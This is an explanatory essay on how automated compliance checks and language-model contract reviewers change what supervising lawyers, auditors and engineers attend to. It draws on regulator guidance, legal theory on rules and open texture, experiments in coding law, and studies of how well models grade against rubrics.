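# How automated compliance checks change what supervising professionals attend to

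## What automated checks and supervising professionals each do

In law, auditing, medicine and engineering, much work goes out only after a supervising professional has approved it. This person is qualified in the field, reviews what others have done and is responsible for it. In many workplaces, the work now goes through an automated check first, which is software that compares it with stated criteria and reports a result for each. A partner in a law firm, for example, may receive a contract with a page of results already attached.

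When software tests some things, a supervisor may change how she examines those things and everything else. She might use the time she saves to read the rest more closely, read only what the software has marked, or carry on as before. The difference lies in her attention, which here means what an observer can record: where she looks and for how long, which issues she raises, and how much weight she gives them.

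### One contract, from draft to approval

In an invented example, a mail-order retailer wants to rent stock-control software from a supplier for three years, and its law firm asks a trainee to draft the contract. She receives the agreed price, the supplier's standard terms and a short note of instructions from the partner. She writes a forty-page draft with several schedules, checking it as she goes against her still limited knowledge. The retailer mentioned to the partner on a call that it takes almost half its yearly orders in the six weeks before Christmas, but the trainee's instructions don't include this.

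The trainee then runs the draft through an automated check, which the firm has set up with the retailer's playbook. A playbook is a law firm's or legal department's written positions on contract terms. Here it serves as the checklist, the set of criteria that a person or program applies in a review. Each criterion is a written condition that the work must meet. The retailer's playbook has twelve criteria, including that the client has at least 30 days to pay, that it can leave the contract on 90 days' notice or less, and that the contract contains data protection terms.

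The software receives only the draft and the twelve criteria. It returns ten passes and two flags. A pass means the software reports that the draft meets a criterion, and a flag marks a possible problem. The trainee deals with the flags and sends the draft and the report to the partner. Four terms of the draft show how much the report and the contract can differ.

| Term in the draft | Result of the check | True state of the contract |
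|---|---|---|
| The client must pay within 14 days | Flag: shorter than 30 days | The flag is right |
| Data protection terms stand in a schedule headed "Information security" | Flag: no data protection terms | The flag is wrong |
| The client can leave on 90 days' notice, but a schedule makes it twelve months for hosting | Pass | The pass is wrong |
| The supplier may suspend the service for maintenance for up to five days, at any time of year | None: no criterion concerns maintenance | The client could lose its system in its busiest weeks |

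The maintenance clause is an uncovered error, meaning one that no item on the checklist tests for. The tool could correctly report twelve passes, and the clause would still be there. Its wording is ordinary, and it would do no harm to most customers. In a June 2026 feature for the *Law Society Gazette*, Joanna Goodman quotes David Howorth of the document-automation company Avvoka, who thinks an invented court citation is the easy case because anyone who looks for the authority will find that it does not exist. The harder case is "a real, plausible clause that is simply wrong". Alex Smith of the software company iManage added in the same feature that court opponents tend to expose false citations, while a mistake in a contract stays hidden until something goes wrong and the parties have to rely on the text.

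The partner knows more than the software did because she remembers the call. She also has to decide whether the agreement does what this client needs, which is a broader test than the software's. If she reads the maintenance clause with Christmas in mind, she will ask the supplier to keep those weeks free, but nothing will prompt her to do so if she reads only the two flagged terms. Once she approves the draft, the client receives a contract that its lawyers stand behind.

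This kind of error can happen without software. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, describes a fictional case in its guidance *Effective supervision*. Six paralegals advised clients on new leases from a housing developer, using a detailed template. When the developer changed its standard terms, the firm did not update the template. The paralegals did not realise they also needed to read the leases, and the partner looked at their current work only when one of them brought her a tricky question. The problem lasted more than five years. An automated check adds to this risk because it produces a report, which a reader can take to cover more than it does.

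### Automation bias, omission errors and commission errors

Many of the terms for misplaced reliance on tools come from research on pilots. Automation bias means giving a tool's output more weight than its reliability warrants. Suppose the firm's own trials showed that the contract tool misses terms placed in schedules in one contract out of ten. A partner who knows this and still takes a page of passes as proof of what the schedules contain shows automation bias. It is not automation bias for her colleague to rely heavily on the same tool to find undefined terms, because the tool made no mistakes on that task in the trials.

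An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not report it. For example, the partner sees a pass beside the notice period and does not open the hosting schedule, so the twelve months stay in the contract. A commission error is acting on a tool's wrong report. If the tool wrongly reports that the draft has no data protection terms and the trainee pastes in a standard clause, the contract then contains two conflicting sets of terms.

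An oversight counts as an omission error only if the reviewer made it because the tool did not flag the problem, and this is hard to establish. A partner who misses the maintenance clause after a clean report might have missed it without the report, because it was on page 31 and they were reading late on a Friday. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing reviewers who have the tool with similar reviewers who do not, so experiments are especially important on this subject and single failures prove little.

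A tool that works as designed can also mislead its users. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, gives an example in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). An audit team uses a tool to find out whether a set of contracts contains leases and to summarise the lease sections. The auditor mistakes the output for a summary of the contracts as a whole, and so does not look for other obligations that might require the company to recognise a provision (an amount set aside for a liability of uncertain size or timing). The FRC classes this as misuse of an output, since the output itself was correct.

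In another of its examples, the instructions are at fault. Someone asks a tool to compare a company's internal controls with criteria one at a time and then combine the results into an overall evaluation, but doesn't ask about weaknesses that several controls share. Even if each result is correct, the overall evaluation may overstate how well the controls work.

### Counterparts in other professions

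An audit manager is in much the same position as the partner. She reviews the workpapers, where the audit team records its tests and evidence, and software may already have recalculated the totals in the accounts or matched invoices to the sampled transactions. The engagement partner above her signs the audit opinion.

Software engineering is an even closer parallel. Before a colleague reviews a proposed change to a program, automated tools check the code against written rules, such as a rule that the program must close every file it opens. The reviewer then sees the change alongside any warnings and decides whether to accept the change. As with the contract, the code can follow every rule and still do the wrong thing for its users.

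A radiologist who reads mammograms with detection software is in a somewhat different position. The software marks regions that may show a tumour, and those marks work as flags. But developers usually train such software on labelled images instead of giving it written conditions, so the radiologist has no checklist showing what it covers. The software also doesn't explicitly pass the regions it leaves unmarked. And the radiologist is often making the diagnosis herself rather than reviewing a junior's draft. Findings from radiology bear on how people respond to marks and to their absence, but they apply less directly to a lawyer who reviews a trainee's reasoning.

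### What supervision is for

The most obvious purpose of supervision is catching errors, and an automated check can do part of this very well. It applies the same twelve criteria to every contract every day, whereas human supervisors often see only some of the work. The SRA accepts that for low-risk, standardised work a supervisor may review a small sample, provided it includes work the junior did not ask her to look at. Where the firm has written down its criteria, software may therefore cover far more documents than a partner would.

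The SRA expects a supervisor's own check to go wider, assessing whether the legal work is accurate and meets the client's needs, whether staff followed the firm's policies, whether any ethical or regulatory considerations arise, and whether the file is in order. Software can test some of this, such as whether a required approval is on file. Deciding whether the work meets the client's needs is mostly a matter of judgement about what is important in the case, and how much, where no written criterion settles it. The partner may decide to argue with the supplier over the Christmas weeks but accept a slightly low liability cap. An automated check can rank its flags, but only by weights that somebody chose before this contract existed.

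That limit applies to checks as defined here, but some current products do more than check. A firm can ask a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, an open question such as "What in this contract could hurt a seasonal retailer?" The FRC lists "critic" among the roles that such models can play in an audit tool. The answer might well mention maintenance, but it would be an opinion with no stated criterion behind it, and the partner would have to weigh it much as she weighs a colleague's.

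Supervision also trains people. The SRA says that a trainee needs a higher proportion of her work checked than someone with a long record of doing it well, and that supervision should always include direct discussion. One of the good practices it collected from firms is to explain each tracked change on a draft. The trainee learns from the payment flag that this client wants 30 days, but she learns the reason only if whoever wrote the playbook included it. The SRA also wants supervisors to see enough of a person's work to notice patterns in it. If the trainee corrects every flagged term before the draft reaches the partner, the partner may no longer see what she got wrong.

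The last purpose is to make a qualified person responsible for the result, which no check can do. The SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI* (August 2026) points out that AI has no legal personality and that solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepared it. In UK audits, the firm and the engagement partner keep full responsibility, according to the factsheet that accompanies the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*.

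### Checks in use in 2026

Official figures mostly count the use of AI in general, which is broader than automated checks. The State Bar of Texas, in *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026), reported that 62% of Texas attorneys used AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Legal research was the most common use, at 53% of those who used AI, and ChatGPT was the most common tool, at 63%. A lawyer who researches a point with ChatGPT produces work that needs checking, so these numbers are better evidence of the demand for checks than of their use. In England and Wales, the SRA's *Sole practitioners' and small firms' use of technology and innovation* (2025) reported that 14% of sole practitioners and small firms had adopted AI. The research included a survey of 138 firms and covered only firms with four or fewer partners and a turnover below £400,000. The Texas and SRA figures describe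 such different populations that comparing them tells us little about either place.

Citation verification is the most obviously needed legal check. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions in cases where generative AI had produced false material. Goodman reports that it contained 1,598 cases on 9 June 2026, including 1,115 in the United States and 59 in the United Kingdom. Most involve invented case law, as in *Cork v Smith*, a 2026 insolvency case. The count covers only what courts noticed and wrote about, and it does not show how many firms verify citations with software. In its warning notice, the SRA asks solicitors to be sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances the argument. A search of a legal database can settle whether a case exists, but a lawyer has to read the judgment to find out whether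 it helps the argument.

It is harder to count how many contracts go through playbook review, the check in the retailer's contract, because the State Bar's headline figures and the SRA's 14% don't separate it from other uses of AI. Regardless, some firms' rules make the person using AI responsible for checking its output. Michael Kennedy told Goodman that at Addleshaw Goddard, anyone who creates something with AI must say so, have checked the output, and be able to provide the sources.

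The audit regulator, the FRC, gives a more specific account. Its factsheet lists automated checks of the arithmetic in financial statements, tools that match supporting documents to samples, and tools that classify contracts, though it mixes current uses with potential ones. It does not mention disclosure checks, which compare the notes to the accounts with a list of what accounting standards require. Auditors worked through such lists on paper long before language models, but the factsheet gives no evidence of how often software now does this. Adoption seems to depend on firm size. Imogen Jones and Richard Highley (2026), in *AI – the future of audit*, write that the six largest firms have embedded AI in a range of audit work while much of the wider market waits. They are lawyers at DAC Beachcroft and give no figures, so this is an informed impression.

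How much the auditor reads depends on how her firm sets up the tool, as two hypothetical cases in the FRC's guidance show. In one, a tool summarises a company's board minutes, and the firm requires the auditor to read the minutes herself too. In the other, a tool searches contracts for signs that the company may have misstated its revenue. Some signs are plain, such as a refund term or a contract length above a set limit, while others need evaluation, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time. The tool turns the signs into a risk score, and the auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold. The firm asks her to consider whether the selection fits her understanding of the company and to stay alert for risk in the contracts left out, but it doesn't ask her to review the tool's classification of each contract. A contract below the threshold may therefore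 go unread by any person in this procedure, although other audit work on revenue may still cover it.

The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that inspection findings at the largest firms continue to arise in areas that need significant judgement and robust challenge, including impairment, revenue and provisions. This pattern may partly reflect where inspectors look, since the FRC directs its inspections toward risk, so it does not establish that software has dealt with the routine errors and left the difficult ones. In June 2025, the FRC also examined how the six largest firms approve automated tools for use on audits, and found that they did not formally monitor the tools' effect on audit quality. Scottish Financial News reported that the firms had mainly tracked how much staff used the tools, for licensing purposes.

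## Applying written criteria and exercising judgement

The retailer's lawyers apply a written criterion when they compare the 14-day payment term with the 30 days in the playbook. No written criterion settles which terms to concede, so they use judgement when they decide to hold out for the Christmas weeks and give way on the liability cap.

The word "settles" is the difficult part of this distinction, because a written criterion can leave most of the decision open. A firm could add "the notice period must be reasonable" to a playbook, but whoever applies it would still have to work out what is reasonable for the particular client and service. Legislators face the same problem when they draft laws, and legal theorists have developed useful ways to describe it.

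### Rules, standards and open texture

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A ban on driving above 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a court or an official gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to what someone has done. Rules usually take more resources to create, while standards take more resources to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator assessing what they did.

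The same trade-off applies to a playbook. A partner may spend an afternoon settling on a notice period of 90 days, whereas a playbook that requires only reasonable notice avoids that work but takes the firm a little time on every contract. The fixed number is therefore more worthwhile the more contracts the firm reviews, which helps explain why playbooks suit routine commercial agreements better than one-off deals.

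Kaplow separates the level of detail from timing, and *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) is organised around the same distinction. A simple rule tends to catch some cases it should leave alone and miss others it should catch. The 90-day criterion would flag a harmless 100-day term for a cheap service and pass a 90-day term for a system the client might need to abandon within a week. The firm can reduce these errors by adding detail, such as a shorter limit for hosting. But each addition takes time to write and covers only the situations its author thought of.

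People worried about the limits of written rules long before software existed. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) quotes a passage from Plato's *Statesman* arguing that no law can lay down exactly what is best for everyone, because people and their actions differ too much. In the modern version, from *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by an area of doubt, a feature he called open texture. His best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart thought that drafting could not eliminate such doubts, because rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts and often have not decided what they want in unforeseen cases.

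One of the retailer's criteria is that the contract contains data protection terms. Suppose a schedule requires the supplier to encrypt the retailer's data but does not cover what the supplier may do with customers' addresses. Two lawyers could both read the criterion correctly and still disagree, one saying that the contract contains data protection terms, although poor ones, and the other that it contains none.

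Some rules remain certain despite open texture. Harry Surden, an American law professor, argued in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* (2011) that the law fixes some outcomes much more firmly than others, and that computers can apply it where the outcome is clear enough. The same criterion can also be clearer in one case than in another. The 30-day payment criterion is easy to apply when the contract counts from the invoice date, but harder when the 30 days run from the client's "acceptance" of the software and another clause treats silence as acceptance. A firm therefore can't permanently divide its checklist into mechanical items and items that need judgement. It can only estimate how often each criterion will require judgement.

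### Four kinds of tool

Products that their makers describe as checking or reviewing legal work can operate quite differently. The table groups them by where in the process judgement is used.

| Tool | Example | Where judgement enters | Who exercises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test in code | Search a case-law database for each case cited in a draft | In choosing the test and what counts as a match | The designer, in advance |
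| Legal rule translated into code | Work out from the dates whether a notice to a tenant meets the statutory minimum | In interpreting the statute | The person who translates it, in advance |
| Language model applying a written criterion | Compare a clause with "the supplier must give reasonable notice before suspending the service" | In writing the criterion, then in reading each clause against it | The author of the criterion; then whoever reviews the model's reading, if anyone does |
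| Language model asked whether the work is good | "Is this a good contract for our client?" | In choosing what to look for and how much each point matters | The person who evaluates the answer |

The open question in the last row leaves the most for a reader to decide, which makes it a useful comparison even though it is not an automated check.

A language model may give different answers to the same input, whereas a fixed test or coded rule always gives the same result. A small change in the wording of a criterion can also change the model's answer. Whether to call that output "judgement" is partly a question of terminology. It matters more for supervision that the model interprets the criterion during the review, so the partner cannot inspect that interpretation beforehand as she could a coded rule.

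One product can combine several of these methods. It might calculate the payment period with a fixed test, use a language model to assess the indemnity, and mark both "pass". Unless the report shows which method produced each result, the partner can't tell which passes depend on the model's interpretation.

### Two series of questions

Suppose a trainee cites a court decision in a written argument. The easiest thing to check is whether the case exists. A fixed test can look it up in a legal database and report a pass if it finds it, but somebody has to choose the database and decide what counts as a match. The test would flag a real case that is too recent for the database, and it would flag a misspelt name if it requires an exact match. A looser test would allow for the misspelling but might also pass an invented case whose name resembles a real one.

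It is harder to check whether the case supports the proposition. If the draft quotes the judgment, software can compare the quotation with the original. More often, the draft paraphrases, and the reader has to establish what the court decided, whether the relevant passage was necessary to the decision, and whether the facts were similar enough for the case to be relevant. A language model can apply a criterion such as "the court decided the point for which the draft cites it". When the holding is clear, the model may well give the answer any lawyer would. But lawyers regularly disagree about how broadly to read a case, and the opposing side will usually have reasons to read it narrowly.

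Whether a cited case is the best authority depends on cases that the draft does not mention. Software can settle parts of this, such as whether a higher court has overruled the decision. Choosing between two sound authorities takes judgement, since one may have closer facts while the other comes from a more senior court but contains a paragraph that hurts the client. The search may also be incomplete. Alex Smith of iManage told Goodman that AI models rely on indexed and published data and so may not have access to all the relevant case law. Addleshaw Goddard addressed this problem by designing its own model to answer legal questions with a message that it has no access to that information and a referral to the firm's research page.

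An indemnity clause in a contract is a promise by one party to cover certain losses of the other. A fixed test for one might search for the word "indemnify". That would miss a clause in which the supplier agrees to "hold the client harmless", and it would pass a contract that says the supplier does not indemnify anyone. A language model would probably interpret both correctly. It could also compare the clause with the playbook, which might require the supplier to cover any claim by an outsider that the software infringes their rights.

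Suppose the retailer's contract contains that indemnity word for word. The clause correctly passes the check. But the retailer's biggest worry is losing its stock-control system in December. The loss would be the retailer's own missed sales rather than an outsider's claim, so the indemnity would pay nothing. Whether the clause suits this client depends on what could go wrong in its business, which the playbook does not cover.

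This is David Howorth's harder case, a plausible clause that is wrong. He wrote that this review problem is starting to build up, but that is his impression, since he gives no figures and his company sells document automation. He is right, however, that such clauses are harder to catch than invented citations, because no public record lists the clauses a seasonal retailer needs.

The contrast depends partly on what information the software receives. If the firm gave a language model the partner's notes of her call with the retailer along with the draft, the model might connect the sales season to the indemnity. The question would still need judgement, but the model's suggestion could help the partner. The firm could also write a new criterion about seasonal losses, which would help with the next seasonal retailer but not with a client who is unusual in some other way.

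### Putting the speed limit and copyright law into code

If writing a criterion down removed judgement, programmers who coded the same clear rule should produce similar programs. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013) with the speed limit, a rule that seems to need no interpretation. They asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to write a program that counted the violations on a recorded drive and issued mock tickets.

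Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reported that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the work. The speeds came from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and the researchers compiled a realistic set of speed limits by hand. They told one group to implement the letter of the law and gave other students a detailed specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed for accuracy.

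*Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, describes students who wrote programs to issue speeding tickets from a car's sensor data. For the same hour-long commute, the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The programs had exact figures for the car's speed and the limit, so the results differed because the students filled gaps in the rule differently. A police officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket, but the car's sensor kept producing readings, so each student had to decide whether a long stretch above the limit was one offence or hundreds. They also had to decide whether to allow a margin, as police officers usually do. The car sometimes exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set at the limit, so a program without a margin would penalise a driver who was trying to comply.

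Most of the students did not like the results. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), an account of the researchers' talk, the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads with the programs they had built. All but one said no, and she agreed only if she could build in an exception for herself.

The groups had different instructions, so the range does not measure how much programmers disagree when given the same ones. The students also had no legal training, and professional programmers working with a lawyer might have agreed more closely. The experiment does establish that a rule with an exact number can leave large choices to the person who codes it. The researchers advised writing a careful specification and testing the program rigorously. A law firm that hands its playbook to a software supplier needs to do the same even for "30 days to pay". Otherwise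 an engineer will decide whether these are calendar days or working days, and whether they run from the date on the invoice or the date it arrived.

Lawyers who write the code themselves also make different choices. In a two-week experiment in late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia translated parts of the country's Copyright Act into code, working up to seven and a half hours a week each. They first defined terms, such as "the use is for research", and then combined them into if-then rules. In the first week, they worked separately on the exceptions for research, criticism, parody and news reporting. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting to agree on key terms, then worked separately on sections about what copyright covers and what infringes it. The researchers compared the files both before and after correcting faulty rules and removing differences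 such as verb tense.

| Average overlap between coders | Week 1, no discussion | Week 2, after agreeing on key terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, before tidying | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, before tidying | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The low figures overstate the disagreement about law because the comparison was of the rules' wording, not their meaning. "If A or B, then C" means the same as two separate rules, "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", but the comparison would count them as different. The coders worked on different sections each week, so the meeting may not explain the whole improvement. With only three participants, the percentages are weak evidence about other coders.

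Some of the differences did concern the law. One coder treated "research or study", an exception in the Act, as a single term. Another separated the two, which fits better with an Australian court decision that considered them separately. The Act also lists matters to which "regard shall be had" when deciding whether a use is fair. One of the three coders treated these as ordinary conditions instead of obligations, although "shall" usually creates a duty. A reviewer would find it hard to spot either choice in a finished program without going back to the Act.

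When the coders reached an open-textured phrase such as "sufficient acknowledgment of the work", they sensibly marked it with an asterisk and noted that a person would have to interpret it. An automated check could similarly return a third result, besides a pass or a flag, to show that the criterion does not settle the matter and that somebody needs to read the clause.

*The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (Merigoux, 2022) explains why the programmer has to make these choices. The machines that run such programs can't reason about law, so the programmer has to make sure the program captures both the letter and the intent of the rule. Merigoux regards this as one case of a general problem in computer science, since every programmer has to express an intention in a form the programming language allows.

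Writing a criterion down means that people make fewer decisions and make them earlier. Once the firm has chosen 30 days and specified how to count them, that one decision replaces hundreds, because nobody needs to consider the question again in an ordinary contract. Hartzog and colleagues point out that algorithms require people to make all the contextual decisions in advance. A police officer can let a driver off after hearing why he was speeding, but a red-light camera can only apply rules that were already set. These often include a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which somebody chose beforehand and which applies to every driver.

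Decisions made in advance are also easy to forget. Surden, who moderated the discussion of the speeding experiment, gave the example of TurboTax, a program Americans use to prepare tax returns. According to Robohub, he said it contains many judgements about tax law, and that the US tax authority accepts them more or less without question.

### How consistently language models apply written criteria

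A language model lets a firm skip the coding. The firm writes a criterion such as "reasonable notice" in plain English, and the model checks each contract against it. The model must therefore interpret the criterion for every document, a step that the students and research assistants did once, in advance. Researchers can measure whether the model interprets the criterion consistently and as an expert would.

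Much of the evidence comes from outside law, from projects in which a language model grades other AI systems against a rubric, or set of written criteria. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei, Hicks and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations, and used the company's GPT-4.1 model to decide whether each answer met them. They then compared the model's decisions with those of physicians on a smaller set of widely used criteria. The model scored about 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and guessing scores about 0.5. In five of the seven subject areas, it agreed with the physicians more closely than the average physician did.

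Physicians applying the same written criteria to the same answers also disagreed with one another quite often, so the score of 0.71 does not necessarily reflect a fault in the model alone. Open texture is a likely reason for the disagreement, since criteria about whether an answer is clear or suitably cautious leave much to the reader's judgement.

*PaperBench* (2025), by Starace, Jaffe, Sherburn and colleagues, also at OpenAI, is closer to software review. AI systems tried to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, and the researchers broke the task into 8,316 small requirements with help from the papers' authors. They tested several models as graders on attempts that people had already graded, and chose o3-mini, which scored 0.83 on a measure that falls when a grader passes work that should fail or fails work that should pass. Breaking a vague goal into small requirements probably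 makes grading easier, but the gap between 0.71 and 0.83 does not prove this because the two projects used different tasks and measures.

OpenAI built the two tests and the models that did the grading. Stronger models have since replaced those graders, so the figures may be too low for a current product. The figures also don't transfer directly to legal supervision, because neither project involved a lawyer reviewing a junior's contract. A model can also be consistent without agreeing with experts, since it could misread the same kind of clause in the same way every time. A law firm could test for both consistency and agreement by running a batch of its own contracts through the tool several times and comparing the results with its partners' decisions.

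Answers to the open question "Is this a good contract for our client?" cannot be scored in a comparable way until someone decides what a good answer would contain. Two runs might raise different concerns, and both might be worth reading. Some users will ask the model to propose criteria and then apply them. The output would look like an ordinary automated check, with a result for each item, but the model would have decided what matters. A partner reviewing this output should start by reading the criteria.

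### The case for explicit criteria

Unwritten judgement can be inconsistent. If a firm's partners don't write down their views on notice periods, two clients with the same needs may get different contracts because different partners reviewed them. Hartzog and colleagues want to preserve human discretion in law enforcement, but they accept that automation can hold people to a more consistent standard and reduce biased enforcement. They propose keeping human decisions in one part of a process when automating another. In contract review, software might compare each draft with the playbook while a lawyer decides which departures to contest. Their argument concerns police powers and punishment, where the stakes differ, so it supports this arrangement only by analogy.

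Explicit criteria also let people prepare. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily work out what it requires. A trainee who has read the playbook can write the 30-day payment term into the first draft, but one who knows only that the partner likes reasonable payment terms has to guess the number of days.

Another advantage is that other people can inspect the decision. In the speeding experiment, which is usually told as a warning about automation, the researchers could run 52 programs on the same drive and see where the results differed. Nobody could do this with 52 police officers, whose decisions might vary with the traffic or the driver's manner. Similarly, the Australian coders' disagreement over "shall" came to light because each of them had to write down an interpretation that a lawyer reading the Act might never have stated.

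Applying a criterion consistently is less desirable when the criterion is wrong. Australia's "robodebt" system automatically compared records to find people the government had supposedly overpaid in welfare. The system contained legal errors, and the government demanded hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe. A class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. Individual officials would also have made mistakes, but probably not the same one so many times. However, one repeated error is easier to trace and correct than many unrelated ones.

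For that to happen, somebody has to be able to challenge the result. The paper on the speeding experiment recommended that the code of enforcement systems stay open to examination, Robohub reports. Surden said that appealing the automated removal of a video for supposed copyright infringement should be as easy as having the video taken down. In a law firm, this would mean that a trainee can dispute a flag as easily as accept it, and that a partner can get a bad criterion changed. Whether a partner can do that depends on who controls the playbook.

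When a language model checks a contract, publishing the criterion doesn't show the supervising partner how the model applied it. She may agree that the supplier must give reasonable notice but disagree that two days is reasonable in December. If the report gives only a pass, she can't see that the check counted two days as reasonable. Quoting the clause beside the result at least lets her see the notice period and object.

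## Who decides what is on the checklist

One of the retailer's twelve criteria requires only that the contract contain data protection terms. Suppose the firm adds a more exact requirement, that the supplier report a data breach within 72 hours. Several people and organisations, most of whom will never see the contract, could have put that figure on the list, even though it looks as if it came straight from a statute.

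### How a 72-hour deadline reaches a playbook

The 72-hour figure comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which the UK kept a version of after leaving. An organisation that decides how to use personal data must, where feasible, report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In this contract, that organisation is the retailer. The supplier only handles the data on the retailer's behalf, so it must tell the retailer "without undue delay", but the regulation sets no number of hours.

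In Kaplow's terms, legislators gave the retailer a rule and the supplier a standard. People who write checklists sometimes apply the retailer's deadline to the supplier. *Legal Productivity Plugin*, Anthropic's introduction to an add-on that reviews contracts with its Claude language models, includes a sample playbook that lists breach notification within 72 hours. A legal team that copies the sample adopts that deadline, even if no one on the team has checked it against the regulation.

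| Who | What they can do to the 72-hour item | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Change the statutory deadline, or set one for suppliers | Legislation is slow, and parties can still agree stricter terms |
| Regulator | Publish guidance on what counts as undue delay | Guidance cannot override the statute |
| Professional body | Recommend the item in a template or guide | Firms can ignore the recommendation |
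| Software vendor | Ship the item as a default, or drop it in the next version | The firm can overwrite it, where the product allows |
| Law firm | Adopt, tighten or delete it for every client | The law and each client's instructions |
| Client | Insist on 24 hours | The supplier may refuse |
| Language model | Propose the item from old contracts or general knowledge | A lawyer can reject it, if the product asks her |

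Advice on what to check can come with a case for using a particular kind of software. Texas Bar's *How to Create a Contract Review Playbook*, a free guide on the bar's website, covers both what a playbook should include and how to use it with "contract-specific AI".

Language models now draft lists as well. LegalOn, a contract-software company, says its product converts a team's checklists, Word documents and spreadsheets into a playbook after a single upload (Policarpio, 2025, *Meet Playbook Agent*). This could save a lot of typing, but a risk that the old documents left out will probably be missing from the playbook too.

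### Defaults in Anthropic's legal plugins

Anthropic released its first legal plugin early in 2026 and twelve more in May, according to Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026), the Italian page of a product announcement. The plugins consist mostly of plain-English instructions to the model, so a lawyer can read choices that a conventional program would express in code.

For the first plugin, the legal team is expected to write its own playbook in a settings file. For each subject, the team gives its standard position, the range it will accept and the terms that should go to a senior lawyer. In the sample, the standard liability cap is 12 months' fees, and anything from 6 to 24 months is acceptable. Anthropic warns that its examples reflect US legal positions, and that teams in other legal systems must change them before relying on the results.

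If the team supplies no playbook, the plugin can still produce a review. Under Anthropic's *review-contract* instructions, the model must tell the user that it found no playbook and offer to help write one. The user can instead choose a generic review against "widely-accepted commercial standards", which the output must label as generic. The instructions list twelve subjects to cover at a minimum and give common problems for six of them, so the model has to supply the standards for the other six itself.

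The twelve subjects include liability, insurance and payment, but not maintenance or service availability, so they do not cover the retailer's Christmas problem. However, under the instructions, the model must also consider the whole contract and ask the user about the business context, so the partner can mention the retailer's sales pattern in reply.

Even a team that writes its own playbook takes on some of Anthropic's judgements. The instructions sort departures from the playbook into green, yellow and red, and green means that no negotiation is needed. One green example is a confidentiality agreement that lasts two years when the team's standard is three, which is described as "shorter but reasonable". A team that had a good reason for choosing three years would disagree and would need to say so in its settings file.

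In a later plugin for commercial contracts, the model drafts the playbook. Anthropic's *Commercial Counsel Plugin* describes a ten-minute interview with the user and then a request for five to ten recently signed agreements. The interview script, Anthropic's *cold-start-interview*, has the model extract the team's positions from those agreements and note where the signed terms differ from what the team said it wanted. The user can then edit the playbook as ordinary text. Signed agreements show what a team accepted, which may be less than it wanted, and they can't show a term that nobody thought to ask for.

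What this plugin does without a playbook is less clear, because its instructions conflict. Anthropic's *review*, the command that starts a review, tells the model to stop and send the user to the interview. Anthropic's more detailed *Vendor Agreement Review* lets the user type "provisional" and get a review that assumes US law and a moderate appetite for risk. The model then looks for common dangers, such as unlimited liability, and must tag every finding as provisional. An English firm would at least see the tag, but would have to remember that it also means the review assumed US law.

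Anthropic says skipping the setup is the most common reason for generic output, but gives no figures. Michael Kennedy of Addleshaw Goddard told Goodman that a firm would need to adapt the plugin to its own types of work, and that the specialist legal products Harvey and Legora can do this for the firm. His firm uses Legora. But someone still has to supply the playbook for those products. Harvey's *Rebuilding Playbook Review as a Multi-Agent System* lists the parts of a playbook rule, including the ideal term, acceptable and unacceptable departures, and whether the contract may omit the clause. Someone therefore has to decide whether an omission matters, but only for clauses that already have a rule.

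Anthropic's later plugin can go beyond the existing list in two ways. After comparing the contract with each category in the playbook, the model should name any standard provisions that are missing, such as insurance requirements. If a term doesn't fit any playbook position, the model should ask the user how serious it is and offer to record the answer. This could bring the maintenance clause to the partner's attention. But the comparison starts from the playbook, so the model would have to notice a clause that no category covers.

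The plugin's monitoring program also suggests an update to the playbook when lawyers have overridden the playbook's position on a clause at least five times in twelve months, and a person decides whether to accept it. This catches positions that no longer match what the team does. It could also lower a sound standard after five concessions to powerful suppliers, unless the person reviewing the update asks why the team gave way. Lawyers can only override positions already in the playbook, so the program will never suggest a new criterion about maintenance.

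### Bamberger's argument about compliance software

*Technologies of Compliance* (2010), by the American law professor Kenneth Bamberger, gives a general account of this problem in the software that companies use to manage regulated risks, especially in finance. Regulators often set a broad aim, such as adequate internal controls, and leave each company to work out how to achieve it. Many companies buy software to do this. Like the students who coded the speed limit, the programmers who build it interpret the law without a lawyer's training or a regulator's authority.

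Bamberger thought the software made this worse because its precise outputs can hide how uncertain a risk is, and people tend to defer to them. The software is also opaque, so neither the company's managers nor its regulator can easily find the interpretation and object to it. He argued that these problems contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and he wanted regulators to gain the technical expertise to oversee such systems.

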